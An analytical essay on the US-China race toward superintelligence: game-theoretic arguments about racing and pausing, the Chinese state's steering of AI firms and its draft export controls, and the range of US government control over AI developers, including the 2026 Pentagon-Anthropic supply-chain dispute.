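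*The Manhattan Trap* is a reply to people who want the United States to race, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. They then argue that these assumptions make the race too dangerous to run, for three reasons:

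- **War.** A state may attack first to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage, as Karl Mueller also warns. Secrecy would not solve this, because a project of that size is hard to hide, and if spies can get in, the rival can steal the results and keep up.
- **Loss of control.** Rivals can keep up with gradual progress, as Arbel and Tokson also argue, so the case for racing needs a sudden leap in ability. That would leave very little time to learn how to control the system.
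- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled an AI that could defeat foreign armies would also have an overwhelming advantage at home. An American victory could end the democracy that it was supposed to protect.

The point about sudden progress is the strongest, because it uses the race supporters' own premise against them. But the argument applies to a state project to build superintelligence first, not to every kind of AI competition. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can try to keep a general technological lead without joining such a race.

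They are too optimistic about checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement. They think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would have few ties to the rest of the economy. Anthropic's plan to stay competitive through self-improving AI suggests otherwise, because the work a treaty would have to forbid might be the same work a company does to keep its customers.

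They also argue that checks need not be perfect, which is true with the payoffs in their table. If p is the chance that the rival is restrained, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p exceeds about 11 per cent. But in their table, a state that holds back while its rival races does only slightly worse than if both raced. If that outcome counted as −50 instead of 0, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but the state would have to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival was restrained.

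### A prize that may harm its winner

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argues on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet that people confuse what AI developers are doing with what it is in their interest to do. Developers say they are racing, and they are clearly going fast, but that does not show that going fast is the best strategy, even for someone entirely selfish. She compares the developers to champions playing chess at an event that awards prizes for checkers.

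Her other image is of several cities, each racing to drag a Trojan horse through its own gates before its enemies bring in theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and if they contain soldiers, the city that wins the race will be the first to fall.

Companies and governments often say that they must go fast because everyone else will, and that asking others to slow down is pointless because the rewards for winning are too great. Both claims depend on the prize being worth having. If it is not, a rival that races is making a mistake, and it may be possible to convince the rival of that. Grace does not claim to know whether the prize is worth having, so she has not shown that racing is wrong, but she has shown that the fact that others are racing is not enough to justify it.

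### The case for a careful leader

Some people who take the danger seriously still think the most careful developer should race, so that a careless one does not build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman describe how a state could reach that conclusion. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they do not, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will, which they consider just as bad because it would end in either Chinese domination or a Chinese loss of control. A government that cares most about its own survival would build it, but would decide against it if an agreement cut the chance of China doing so to less than 10 per cent.

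Aschenbrenner doubted that any such agreement would last. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as saying that a few months' delay could leave a country behind for good, so each side would be too tempted to break it. The essay also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and threaten to retaliate if attacked. With superintelligence, he argues, building it and using it are the same act, so a side that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. He thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. The formula above gives 50 per cent if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, but most people would surely think doom worse, which would lower the threshold. His point about retaliation is better, because it explains why being left behind could be so dangerous.

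The race model also partly supports the case for a careful leader. At an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 60 per cent to zero. But the extra lead has to come from advantages such as more chips or better researchers, not from skipping precautions. The leader must also use the lead for safety work, and the follower must not become more hostile as it falls behind. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a large lead would be stable, because a rival with no hope of winning has the most reason to attack. If the race is close enough for the rival to still have a chance, it may not attack, but the leader will not have enough time for safety work.

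*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes an argument for racing that does not depend on the leader being careful. It describes a "suicide region" in which companies release AGI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. A greater catastrophe enlarges this region and deters no one. A shared disaster harms a company whether it released the system or waited, so waiting offers no protection against a rival that will go ahead regardless. The trust dilemma differs because it allows for a rival that would also stop.

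Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, bring these possibilities into one model. They extend the model by Armstrong and colleagues so that disaster can be worse than losing, and give each of two states a choice between pausing and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Four situations can result:

- Both states pause because they fear disaster more than defeat.
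- Both race because they fear defeat more, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.
- The leader pauses, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

A smaller reward for winning makes a joint pause easier, and doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can do the same. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Even so, the researchers say that the room for a stable pause currently looks limited, although they think it is growing as more people come to see AI as dangerous. Supporters of racing are right that a pause by the leader alone would not stop the race. For the follower to pause as well, it would have to believe that the prize could harm it too.

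## How far the Chinese state directs AI development

Whether China would join a pause depends on what its leaders want. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a race to AGI with hardly any evidence that Beijing was running one. The Chinese government has far more power over its AI companies than Washington has over American ones. But a government can control companies closely without ordering them to build AGI, so showing that Beijing is racing requires evidence of how it uses that power.

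### The state's tools

In 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national plan for the country to keep up with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mainly about using the technology. It set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

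Plans like these show local officials and state companies what Beijing will reward, but most of the money comes through other channels. One is the guidance fund, a government investment fund meant to earn a return while serving official priorities. In March 2025 Beijing announced a $138 billion state venture capital fund for AI and other advanced technologies, according to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Officials expect to raise the money over about 20 years, partly from private investors. Cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen also issue compute vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for renting computing power.

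The Communist Party has influence inside companies too. Chinese law requires firms to let the party set up branches, and in 2021 state bodies bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, a stake that came with a board seat. Regulators can also intervene more forcefully. In 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after Jack Ma, who founded both companies, criticised regulators in a speech.

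China also has its own tradition of mobilisation, the "whole-nation system", in which the state concentrates money and people on one priority. China used it to build its first nuclear weapons and satellite. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to use a new version of the system for AI. He also called for an emphasis on practical applications in the same passage, so both sides of the argument about AGI can cite it. The clearest example of the system is in semiconductors, where a state-led fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024 to build up the domestic industry.

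The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls China's approach "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to take companies over. Officials can already influence them through data rules, model registration, purchasing and access to computing power. The agency that supervises China's largest state companies is pushing them to buy more compute and to find uses for AI. The current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services. A takeover could also backfire, because the best engineers might leave a laboratory that answered mainly to bureaucrats.

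### Who owns the developers

DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a fund in Hangzhou that used AI to trade shares and had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export. In 2023 he set up DeepSeek, and High-Flyer paid for its early work without venture capital. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither the Chinese nor the American government had much idea of what DeepSeek had achieved until it became famous in January 2025.

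Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a publicly traded company that can fund AI from its online shopping and cloud computing businesses, much as Amazon does. In February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. In 2024 it disclosed a stake of about 36 per cent in a competitor, Moonshot AI, the start-up that makes the Kimi models. Moonshot has also raised money from venture capital firms.

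The state is more visible among the investors in Z.ai, the Tsinghua University spin-off. Funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in it in 2025. Z.ai and another start-up, MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By Graylin's figures, Z.ai earns over 60 per cent of its revenue by installing models on business customers' own computers, while MiniMax earns roughly 70 per cent by selling access to its models abroad.

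Chinese AI companies look much more like their American competitors than like parts of a state weapons programme. They compete with each other for customers, and Graylin says they do so mainly to survive. He also accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks important national interests are at stake. The state has recently pressed some leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

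### Counting private and public money

According to Stanford HAI, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones. For generative AI, the figures were $163.6 billion and about $1.5 billion.

The data come from Quid, which tracks private investments such as venture capital in AI firms that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They leave out government-backed funding, which matters more in China. They are also a poor guide to what companies spend on their own projects, since Alibaba can build a data centre, and High-Flyer could start DeepSeek, without a funding round.

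Stanford HAI also estimates the missing state money, based on research into guidance funds. It puts the funds' total investment across all industries between 2000 and 2023 at $912 billion, of which about $184 billion, or a fifth, went to AI companies. The estimate depends heavily on which companies count as AI companies, and it leaves out compute vouchers, tax breaks and government contracts.

For comparison, Stanford HAI puts American public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. Adding each government's money to private investment since 2013 changes the picture a good deal:

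| Billions of dollars | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 to 1 |
| Private investment, 2013–25 | 757.3 | 131.8 | 5.7 to 1 |
| Private investment, 2013–25, plus estimated public money | 777.7 | 315.8 | 2.5 to 1 |

The last row is only a rough guide. The public figures cover different years and different kinds of spending, and some Chinese deals may appear twice because a guidance fund and a private investor bought shares in the same round. Even so, the 23 to 1 ratio clearly exaggerates the American lead, which is still large. To match American private investment in 2025, China would have needed another $273.5 billion that year, about one and a half times what the guidance funds had put into AI companies in 24 years.

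Bank of America's forecast for 2025 suggests a bigger role for the state. The bank expected Chinese AI capital expenditure of up to $98 billion, with the government providing as much as 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion). The government's share would be roughly 0.3 per cent of China's GDP, compared with 0.4 per cent of US GDP for the Manhattan Project at its peak. Although this is a bank's forecast rather than an official budget, and data centres can serve hospitals and factories as well as frontier developers, it is evidence against the view that the Chinese state is a minor investor in AI.

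### Is AGI a goal of the state?

The Commission is the most prominent advocate of the view that Beijing wants to reach AGI first. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have made a more detailed case. They argue that Chinese researchers with state support are pursuing general intelligence by several routes, including large language models and methods that imitate the brain. If they are right, comparing the size of language models could miss the most important part of the effort.

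Some Chinese scientists want a national AGI programme. Zhu Songchun left the University of California, Los Angeles, and in 2020 founded the government-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 he urged the government to give AGI the same importance as the programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. The usual English translation of a Politburo statement that year also mentions AGI, but as Luong warns, the Chinese term can mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that equals people. Zhu's proposal is also ambiguous evidence of state direction, because he would hardly have needed to make it if the government were already doing what he asked.

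Graylin argues that China mainly wants AI to be used throughout its economy and in other countries. He points out that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots and that developers abroad have built more than 180,000 models on Qwen. He likens this to a stag hunt in which the United States pursues the stag (superintelligence) while China collects hares (useful products). Graylin knows the industry from the inside, having spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, but that career and his support for narrower export controls mean he is not a neutral observer.

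Graylin's stag hunt analogy is circular. In a stag hunt, no hunter can catch the stag alone, but people who want America to race think America can build superintelligence alone. In Katzke and Futerman's version, the stag is restraint. Graylin's evidence about what China is doing may still be right, but it does not show that trying to build superintelligence alone must fail.

Both readings also tend to treat China as one actor. Liang has said that DeepSeek's aim is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. It already has models with more than 2 trillion. So Chinese companies may be racing towards AGI while their government cares mostly about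 robots, hospitals and exports. American companies would then face Chinese competitors at the frontier even without a Chinese Manhattan Project.

Sources also disagree about how closely Chinese AI companies work with the military. Kahl and Mitre credit China with close cooperation between the two. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency. American officials have accused DeepSeek of helping China's military. Chinese military contracts are often secret, so the lack of public evidence does not prove these claims wrong. Without such evidence, though, outsiders should not treat close cooperation as an established fact.

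### Open models and the draft export controls

Most Chinese developers publish their best models, which a government trying to reach AGI before its rival would have an obvious reason to keep secret. Graylin thinks they publish because of commercial competition, not a national strategy. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers and MiniMax wanted programmers to build on its models.

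An article on the legal and policy site Lawfare gives a more strategic explanation, comparing open models with the subsidised telephone equipment that China exported to Ethiopia and other countries about twenty years ago. Customers who bought the cheap equipment then depended on Chinese suppliers for the rest of the network. A model that costs almost nothing could likewise bring in customers for Chinese chips and cloud services. The two explanations can both be true, because officials can find a use for something that companies started for profit, and reaching AGI first is not the purpose in either.

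A company that is slightly behind also has less to lose from openness than the leader does, because it gives away fewer secrets and gains users who might otherwise have bought an American product. It is unclear whether Chinese developers would stay open if they took the lead.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three tests:

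- Training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. No released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- The model ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or how often people use it.

According to The Straits Times, the rule also applies only if the model was trained on "important data", a legal term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. This condition could make the rule much narrower, depending on how officials apply it. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, describes exports that would be banned outright. These include AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure,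 and large models offered as services after training on "core data", the most sensitive category.

The draft export controls would still allow open release. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the state-run Global Times, reports that they exempt technology a company has already published and that the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development. With an automatic licence, a company could go ahead once it had registered. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

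Beijing would nevertheless gain the power to restrict open AI models later. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke makes this point in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, and the interim rules support it. Since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, even though the list is still a draft. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may refer to publishing a model openly. In early December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

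The draft would also make it harder to sell a Chinese developer to a foreign company. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese officials reviewed the deal on security grounds and had it reversed. Under the proposed rules, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had already moved abroad.

These controls show that Beijing regards its best models as strategic assets rather than ordinary exports. But officials have previously used the same list for rare earths and battery materials, in which China leads and can put pressure on its customers. A government might add AI to the list to protect an AGI programme or simply a successful industry. The test based on how often people use a model fits the second purpose better, because a popular model need not be anywhere near AGI.

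### The dialogue with Washington

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account of the agreement. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

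Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings and share good ways of testing advanced models, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). As Bessent describes it, this agreement is broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Chinese state media's account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

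None of these measures limits how powerful a model either country may build. The wider dispute over technology has continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

The dialogue is good news for anyone worried about accidents, but it is little evidence about whether China is racing. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear missiles while both were still building them. A Chinese government would want warning of a dangerous American accident whether it had no interest in AGI or was trying to catch up. If it was trying to catch up, it might also hope that talks would slow the United States down.

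### Evidence that would separate the readings

Observers would learn more from how Beijing distributes chips and money than from its speeches. The two readings lead to different expectations:

| | If Beijing is trying to reach AGI first | If it mainly wants AI in wide use | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Officials reserve scarce chips for one or two very large training runs | Many companies get chips, largely to serve customers | Rival companies train separate models, all far smaller runs than the largest American ones |
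| **Money** | A large budget goes to a few laboratories | Funds, vouchers and state purchases support many firms | Public figures show money spread widely |
| **Openness** | Developers stop publishing their best models | Developers keep publishing, with some state checks | Most still publish, but officials may soon be able to refuse |
| **Military work** | Leading developers join secret state projects | Most of their customers are civilian | American accusations, but little public evidence |

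The last column fits the second reading better in every row, though a secret programme would leave few traces there. Limits on foreign travel by leading researchers would not show which reading is right, because a government may also guard talent for commercial reasons.

Luong suggests that a shortage of chips could also explain China's strategy, which makes all this evidence harder to interpret. If Chinese factories one day make enough advanced chips and the government still puts adoption first, the shortage was not the reason.

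After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Graylin reports, the Chinese government required its companies to get approval before buying any. This is an early hint that Beijing is not trying to reach AGI as soon as possible, since a government with that goal would probably have let companies buy all they could. But Beijing may have accepted a delay to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, and a strong domestic chip industry would also let China race later without depending on American suppliers.

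## Degrees of government control over AI companies

The Chinese government steers its AI companies without owning them, and the American government could do much the same. There are several steps between leaving the companies alone and nationalising them, though people who argue about a Manhattan Project for AI often write as if those were Washington's only two options. American officials took or threatened some of these intermediate steps in 2026.

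### Seven steps from promises to ownership

| Step | What the state gains | What the company keeps | US legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Promises and some information | Every decision, including whether to keep its promises | None needed |
| Reporting and testing rules | Knowledge of what new models can do | Its goals, products and owners | The Defense Production Act for some reports; compulsory testing would probably need a new law |
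| Procurement terms | Use of a model on the government's conditions | The right to refuse and lose the sale | Contract law, plus laws on excluding risky suppliers |
| Priority orders | First place in the queue | Its product, its owners and its other customers, who have to wait | The Defense Production Act |
| Part-ownership | A share of the profits, and sometimes votes or a veto | Day-to-day management | No general law; the Trump administration has acted without Congress |
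| Compelled merger | Chips and researchers under one direction | Little independence, though its owners might keep shares | No law clearly allows it |
| Full ownership | Control of everything the company has | Nothing, but its former owners get compensation | Almost certainly a new law |

This ranking is approximate. A non-voting 10 per cent stake may disrupt a company less than a priority order that delays service to its other customers. A regulator that can block a release also has more control over a product than most shareholders do.

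Courts would make the last two steps difficult. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even though Congress had passed the Defense Production Act two years earlier. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, which would be expensive because some frontier developers belong to the most valuable companies in the world.

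*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a partnership with American companies is more likely than a takeover, partly because officials would want willing partners. Leslie Groves had a similar reason to persuade DuPont, rather than force it, to build his plutonium plant. The paper also calls large nationalisations "things of the past". That is still true of outright takeovers, but the Trump administration has bought stakes in dozens of companies.

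### Soft nationalisation

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted "soft nationalisation", in which the American government would gain control of frontier developers through many separate legal and commercial tools.

Cheng and Katzke started from the government's wish to stay ahead of its rivals militarily. They argued that officials would want more say over AI companies once AI mattered for autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. But taking the companies over could destroy the competition that put them ahead, and it would be very hard to do. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built AI into the rest of their businesses, so the government could not easily separate the AI laboratories from the rest. Cheng and Katzke therefore expected officials to add controls as their worries grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

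They listed thirteen groups of tools, most of which range from mild to severe. With computing power, for example, the government might first ask who owns the chips, then cap how much computing power any one project may use, and eventually decide who gets any. With management, it might start with an official adviser and end by choosing the chief executive.

In one scenario, set in 2029, American spies learn that China is developing swarms of AI-controlled drones, and the news leaks. The US government responds by making developers devote substantial resources to military work, putting officials on their boards and requiring permits for the newest chips, but it leaves ownership of the companies unchanged. In another scenario, set in 2035, the government does buy a company outright, but only a small biotech start-up whose AI has made deadly viruses easy to design.

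"Soft nationalisation" is a useful idea because a government can get most of what it wants from a company without buying it. But the term is too broad, because Cheng and Katzke's tools include ordinary contracts and inspections. Federal inspectors work inside US nuclear power stations, and that does not make the stations nationalised. The term better describes cases where the state decides what a developer builds or whom it serves.

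They also expected control to increase step by step, but so far it has not. President Biden ordered AI companies to report on their most powerful models, and Trump cancelled the order. A year later, Trump's officials threatened to use much stronger powers under the law Biden had used for his order.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sorted the possible demands by the strength of their legal basis. He gave the best arguments for both sides, although he later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

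Information is the easiest thing for a government to demand from AI companies. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to gather information from industry. The order required companies to report on their training, the results of attempts to make their models misbehave, and their model weights.

The government's legal footing is much stronger under Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. Federal buyers use this power regularly, including for software, and its legality is well established. An AI company under such an order would keep selling the same model to the same customers, but it would have to fill the government's requests first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was relying on this power when it asked for DX ratings.

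Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks national defence requires. Officials rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, has found that officials have otherwise barely used the power to allocate goods since the 1950s.

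Anyone planning a national project would probably look at the allocation power first. Chips are materials and data centres are facilities, so a president could try to direct them to one developer without merging any companies. This reading of the text is plausible but untested.

It is much less clear whether the government can use the Act to change what a company makes. Suppose the Pentagon wants an existing model without the company's contractual limits on its use. Officials could argue that this is the same product on different terms, since the weights stay the same. The company could answer that the limits are part of its service and that it doesn't sell a version without them to anyone. Federal regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the government has the slightly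 stronger argument because the allocation power is broad.

An order to retrain a model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks more like a new product, and by default companies may reject orders for things they don't supply. The Supreme Court has been sceptical when officials claim vast powers under vague laws, and it used that reasoning to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

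The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones are a partial precedent. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests. The FBI relied on a weaker law, so the government would have a better case under the Defense Production Act, but judges might still hesitate to make a company build something it objects to. A company could also argue that its choices in training a model are speech protected by the Constitution. Courts have not settled that question.

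Refusing an order carries criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. The extension in force when Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026 ran through September of that year.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Rozenshtein was writing about a real threat. The Department of Defense had been using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic gives the start as March 2025 in a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, and says the department demanded Claude for "all lawful uses" in September 2025. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance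 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. On Tuesday 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until Friday to accept the wording. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that if Anthropic refused, the department might declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to take its technology anyway.

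Rozenshtein points out that the two threats contradicted each other, since an order under the Act would have meant that the armed forces needed Claude, while the label would mean that they could not trust it. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected that Congress had passed the Act to mobilise industry, not to help officials "extort American companies". They warned that misusing the Act would end its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

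Anthropic held out. By Friday, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently given up on the Act. It targeted the company's sales instead. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the actions Trump and Hegseth took between 27 February and 3 March. They labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth nevertheless allowed a six-month transition in which Anthropic would keep serving the armed forces.

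The department had used two procurement laws to apply the label, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one of the designations and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She called the government's evidence "slim". She concluded that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, and had no real basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its own model (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

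The other case concerned a 2018 supply-chain security law and went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April three judges refused to suspend the label while they considered the case. The country was at war with Iran, and they did not want to manage the military's AI purchases to spare one company a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the label by two votes to one.

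The judges disagreed about what counts as a risk. The law covers suppliers who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, read this to include any supplier who controls how the product behaves. Anthropic had said openly that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that it would add more. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but ruled that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who is honest about its restrictions and enforces them openly is not the kind of danger Congress had in mind.

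Henderson's reading seems more natural, because every software company controls how its product behaves. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about "hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to any government contractor (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The majority could answer that few contractors are in an open dispute with the Pentagon about what their product should refuse to do.

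The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's decision remained in force after the September ruling, so the claim in War on the Rocks that courts have found the label unlawful is true of only one of the two designations.

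### How far compulsion went

Hegseth never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so it is unknown whether a court would have enforced one. The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) called the threat probably the most expansive AI regulation an American government had ever attempted. That may fairly describe the demand, but Anthropic did not have to change Claude.

In 2026 the government stopped the military from buying from a company that wanted to sell to it under certain conditions. This was nearly the reverse of wartime production control, in which officials in 1943 made factories accept military orders.

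The ban was also narrower than Hegseth and Trump had first announced. In the California case, government lawyers said that defence contractors could still use Claude for other clients. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' Pentagon work, but does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it.

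Anthropic says its dispute with the Pentagon has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could afford to refuse the Pentagon because it had thousands of other customers. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that the company listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, while the Pentagon was still excluding it.

The episode may have had more effect on other companies. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that blacklisting Anthropic would show them how far the government would go to get its way. Baker similarly argues that officials can sometimes get what they want merely because they might use the Act. That is plausible, but other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before Hegseth issued his ultimatum. By then, Anthropic was alone among its peers in not supplying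 a new internal military network, according to Courthouse News Service's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

Competition therefore gave the Pentagon much of what it might otherwise have had to force companies to provide. Officials can do without one supplier when several others offer a similar model. They would have a stronger reason to use the Act if one company were far ahead, or if the government had merged the developers, leaving no other supplier.

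### Public shares in AI companies

Part-ownership has attracted interest from both parties. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Anthropic did not take part. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that Bernie Sanders had proposed a 50 per cent public stake.

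The Financial Times reported in July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a smaller figure, 5 per cent from each leading company, so that the public could share in the industry's growth (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

A 50 per cent public stake would dilute investors' holdings far more than a 5 per cent stake. If a company issued new shares to give the public 5 per cent, an investor who had owned 10 per cent of the company would then own 9.5 per cent. If the public received 50 per cent, the same investor would own 5 per cent. If the public's shares carried votes, a 50 per cent stake would also let the government block almost any decision that shareholders make.

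The Trump administration has already acquired stakes in 41 companies outside frontier AI during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Many of the companies are in chips, critical minerals and nuclear energy. The largest stake by value is in Intel, where the Commerce Department agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for about 10 per cent of the company. By February 2026 the government had committed about $10 billion in all, roughly 1.4 per cent of what the four largest AI spenders planned to invest that year.

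Control does not always increase with the size of the stake. In 2025 the U.S. government got a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some of the company's decisions. Companies may also agree to a stake under pressure. Trump asked Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, for 10 per cent of the company days after publicly calling for him to resign.

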